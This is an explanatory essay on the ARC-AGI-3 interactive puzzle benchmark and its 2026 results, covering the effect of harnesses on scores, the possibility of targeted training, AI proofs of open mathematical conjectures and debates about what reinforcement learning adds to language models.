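Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player acts. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a game may let the player press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A language model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." but no explanation of what winning involves.

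The designers used only ideas that people can grasp without schooling, such as that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine its idea with others. After the first level, a program that acts at random should win less than once in 10,000 tries.

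Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

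The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a is the AI's number of actions on a level and h is the number used by a middling person among those who completed it, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. (In official runs, the Foundation stops a model at about five times the human number, so the slower one would actually earn nothing.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that matched people on every first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

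In March, all four leading models that the Foundation tested scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%. By December, models were close to the maximum in one of two test setups:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
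| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The last three rows come from the December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

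### Noticing an effect without learning the rule

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two early models, along with their written reasoning. The most common failure was to notice what an action did without drawing any conclusion from it. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container, and by its sixth, it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected these observations, and it scored 0%.

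The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. In another game, it correctly noticed that movements were mirrored, but instead of using this, it interpreted the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn.

Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a third game in 37 actions using the wrong rule, that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. The first level alone would have suggested that Opus had learned the rule, just as BERT's early scores suggested that it could follow an argument.

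Missing records of earlier reasoning may also explain some of these failures. When OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games, they found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness began dropping the oldest moves too. A model may repeatedly try to work out what sort of game it is playing because it no longer has access to its earlier conclusions. This would explain GPT-5.5's wandering better than Opus 4.7's clicks, since Opus's mistake persisted.

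People's early lead may also have come partly from seeing the games as pictures, while the model saw blocks of numbers. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games, as closely as it could, in short strings of text, and in these versions people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The Foundation disputes that perception was the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could win some games from the same grids of numbers when people gave it a strategy.

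### How much did the harness contribute?

OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced the oldest part of a long record with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. Those games are easier than the private ones, so the 38.3% isn't comparable with the official 7.8%.

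The Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which also cost less to run. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used results from two different tests. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

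Constantin's title is still an overstatement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same help, and on easier games, so most of the difference between the two scores must come from the models themselves. The adapter also contains nothing about the games, unlike a harness built at Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. In that case, the designers presumably supplied much of the cleverness. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, and the settings and cost are reported with the results.

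The adapter supplies memory, which a human player already has, and that memory may not mainly be preserving reasoning. According to Constantin, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", when it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. If so, a good part of the gain came from keeping a usable record of the game. By Wu's standard, the ability belongs to the model and its memory together, and the 62.7% is the better estimate of what Astra can do when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

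Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but this measure of efficiency doesn't count thinking. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, and most of the games take a person only a few minutes.

### Rules written in shorthand

The replays show that the models' methods changed along with their scores. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the Foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before. GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the position and plan its moves. The Foundation calls these representations compact symbolic world models.

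Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, so a model's description of its own thinking needs checking. Astra's notes are better evidence of its thinking, because in the standard harness they are one of the few ways a discovery on level 1 can affect play on level 5. Researchers could test the notes much as they tested Othello-GPT's board, by changing one rule, such as swapping the effects of two keys, and seeing whether Astra's next moves followed the altered rule.

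Even without that test, the scores are hard to explain unless Astra learned the rules. The later levels, which count for most of the score, require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones, and players almost never pass them by luck. Astra's weights didn't change during a game, so it must have learned the rules from its own experiments as it played. This is a much stronger result than learning which object is a "dax". As with AdA, though, the parts were familiar. Every game uses things like objects, symmetry and simple physics, and the player has to discover a new arrangement of them.

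### Training on similar games

A model could also do well because it had practised on thousands of similar games. The Foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier tests. Its researchers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without naming the test or saying what the numbers stood for. In its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)", which uses the correct colour code for these puzzles, so it must have learned the code in training. The Foundation says a company could go further by having a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over.

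The private games are meant to prevent this by differing from the public ones, but a large enough collection of invented games might still include similar ones. Companies also receive the test games when their models play them over the internet, and the Foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks. It keeps another 55 games for a competition in which entrants' systems must run offline. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so a system can score high without a leak, though the entrants built their systems for this one test.

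The best evidence of targeted training concerns Claude Opus 5. It scored 30.2%, about twenty times the 1.5% that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller, and it was statistically level with two other models. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules by playing. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

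Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre but can't tell what Anthropic used. One collection of games is also a small sample. Still, a model that has many game rules stored and picks the closest would be expected to state the rules before its first move. That strategy would score well on ARC-AGI-3 wherever the closest rule was close enough. Running the same test on GPT-6 Astra would be more informative than another leaderboard score.

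### A proof that was in no corpus

Open mathematical problems partly avoid this difficulty, because a proof that nobody has found can't be in the training data. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in the theory of computation.

A unique game is a colouring puzzle. Lines connect some of the points in a network, and each line has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. With three colours, a rule might pair red with green, green with blue and blue with red. If the first point is red, the second has to be green. It is easy to find out whether some colouring obeys all the rules: pick a colour for one point, follow the lines, and start again with another colour if two rules clash. The conjecture is about puzzles in which some rules have to fail. For any small number ε, if there are enough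 colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish between puzzles in which

- some colouring obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules, and
- no colouring obeys more than a share ε.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof implies that for many practical problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard too.

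The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so confidence in the proof doesn't have to depend on how persuasive it sounds.

A language model writes such a proof one token at a time, so in that sense it is completing text, but that doesn't explain how it finds the proof. Something in the model has to favour steps that are likely to lead to a proof, as AlphaZero's network does when it picks out the few moves worth searching. The model can't have copied the proof, and it can't have found it by trying continuations blindly until Lean accepted one. A proof with 300 steps and only two plausible options at each would have about 10^90 combinations,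 more than anyone could check.

### Is recombination enough?

The sceptic's better reply is that the model recombines known techniques. Mathematicians have published a huge number of them, and a system that knows them all and can keep trying combinations might prove a great deal without forming a new concept. Some of the year's results look more like recombination than the Unique Games proof does. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) describes one about convex solids, which have no dents or holes. Hugo Hadwiger conjectured in 1957 that any such solid can be covered by eight smaller copies of itself, moved but not turned. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two of its corners. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois proved the conjecture using the model Gemini 4 Carbon. The model found the proof with minimal human involvement,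 but the mathematicians had started from an established restatement of the problem, which asks how many directions of light are needed to illuminate the whole surface.

Quanta Magazine's November 2026 report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* gives the sceptic another case. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

y² = x³ − 2

One solution in whole numbers is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383. This is a solution in fractions, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its solutions in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1. Using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from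 at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit.

In this case, AI extended a record without supplying a new idea. This is evidence against the view that these systems invent a concept whenever they need one. It is weaker evidence that they can't invent concepts, because human specialists had worked with the same technique for two decades and hadn't replaced it either.

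Recombination also covers human proofs, which the sceptic does not intend. Every proof in Lean, whether by a person or a model, consists of permitted steps that somebody already knew. If a construction that a leading specialist calls completely new still counts as recombination, the word no longer distinguishes models from mathematicians. To restore that distinction, the sceptic would have to specify how far a result must be from earlier work to stop counting as recombination, and then measure that distance.

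The construction may still not be a concept for the model. To finish the proof, the model had to define an object nobody had described and infer things about it, which is part of having a concept. The other part is recognising further cases where the object applies. A mathematician who had invented the construction would look for other problems it solves. The model may have lost it when the session ended, unless someone put the proof into its next prompt or round of training. Researchers could test this by giving a model the construction without the original problem and seeing whether it finds new uses for it.

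The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026, is a similar case. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions prove the same theorem, but someone who had only the longer one might know that the hypothesis is true without being able to say why. Some of the cut may have been repetition, and some may reflect a better grasp of what the proof needs, but the line counts can't distinguish the two.

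### Who poses the problem?

Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told Nakanune.ru that neural networks only solve problems people have already posed, and that nobody yet knows whether they can formulate scientific problems of their own. The objection has some force for the unique games conjecture, because proving it doesn't show that the model could have thought of it. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and recognizing that this one problem might explain why so many others are hard was itself a major contribution.

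But proving something difficult does involve posing smaller problems. A long proof goes through intermediate statements, and someone has to guess which ones are true and useful before trying to prove them. ARC-AGI-3 similarly requires the player to decide what to aim for. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks the games and the year's proofs draw on the same abilities: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. The team thinks models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. It plans its next test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas.

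### Reinforcement learning after text

After training a model to predict the next token, companies train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations, code and formal proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists both kinds of training as part of the work that went into the model.

In a simple version, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and each receives a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then reduces

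loss = −Σ (r − average r) · log p(solution)

Suppose one solution out of four is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write the right solution, including the reasoning that led to the answer, and less likely to write the wrong ones. With a weight of 1, the formula would be the loss for next-token prediction on the right solution. But here the model wrote that solution itself, and it is trained to repeat it only because it was right.

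Researchers disagree about whether this adds abilities or draws out ones that the model already had. Yue and colleagues made the case for drawing out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and let each try a problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

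1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to 0%. With one try at each problem, the trained model does far better. With 200 tries, the original has a 98% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the original models overtook them when both had many tries. Reinforcement learning seemed to make the models choose more reliably among solutions they could already produce, and to narrow the range of those solutions.

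Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA reached a different conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. Training tended to help most where the original had been weakest. So the earlier result may partly reflect short training on subjects that the models already handled well. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

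The Foundation's report leans towards the view that reasoning draws out what a model already knows. It says that reasoning models can automate a subject only if the original model knows enough about it and a program can check the answers exactly, and it infers that their reasoning is tied to their knowledge. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the year's proofs fit this view well. But ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be a subject that models didn't know, and GPT-6 Astra almost completed it within six months. Either the report was wrong about how closely reasoning depends on knowledge, or companies had by then trained their models on enough similar games to make the subject familiar. Testing Astra on games from outside the series would also help to decide between these explanations.

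Reinforcement learning can add abilities in some settings. AlphaZero's network started with random parameters and no ability at chess, but in self-play, every game that isn't drawn gives one side a success to learn from. A language model that never solves a problem gets a reward of 0 every time, so every weight in the formula is also 0 and the model learns nothing. Training on text therefore has to make the first successes likely enough to happen. Solving easier problems can then lead to solving harder ones, so a model may end up far from anything it could have done at the start, even if each step only strengthened something it could already do occasionally.

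The distinction between drawing out an existing ability and adding a new one may not hold for a proof as long as that of the Unique Games Conjecture. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so with unlimited tries the original model would eventually write any proof, but that wouldn't mean it already had the ability. Yue and colleagues' comparison works because a few hundred tries are feasible. It can't show whether the original model had an ability if finding it would take more tries than anyone could run.
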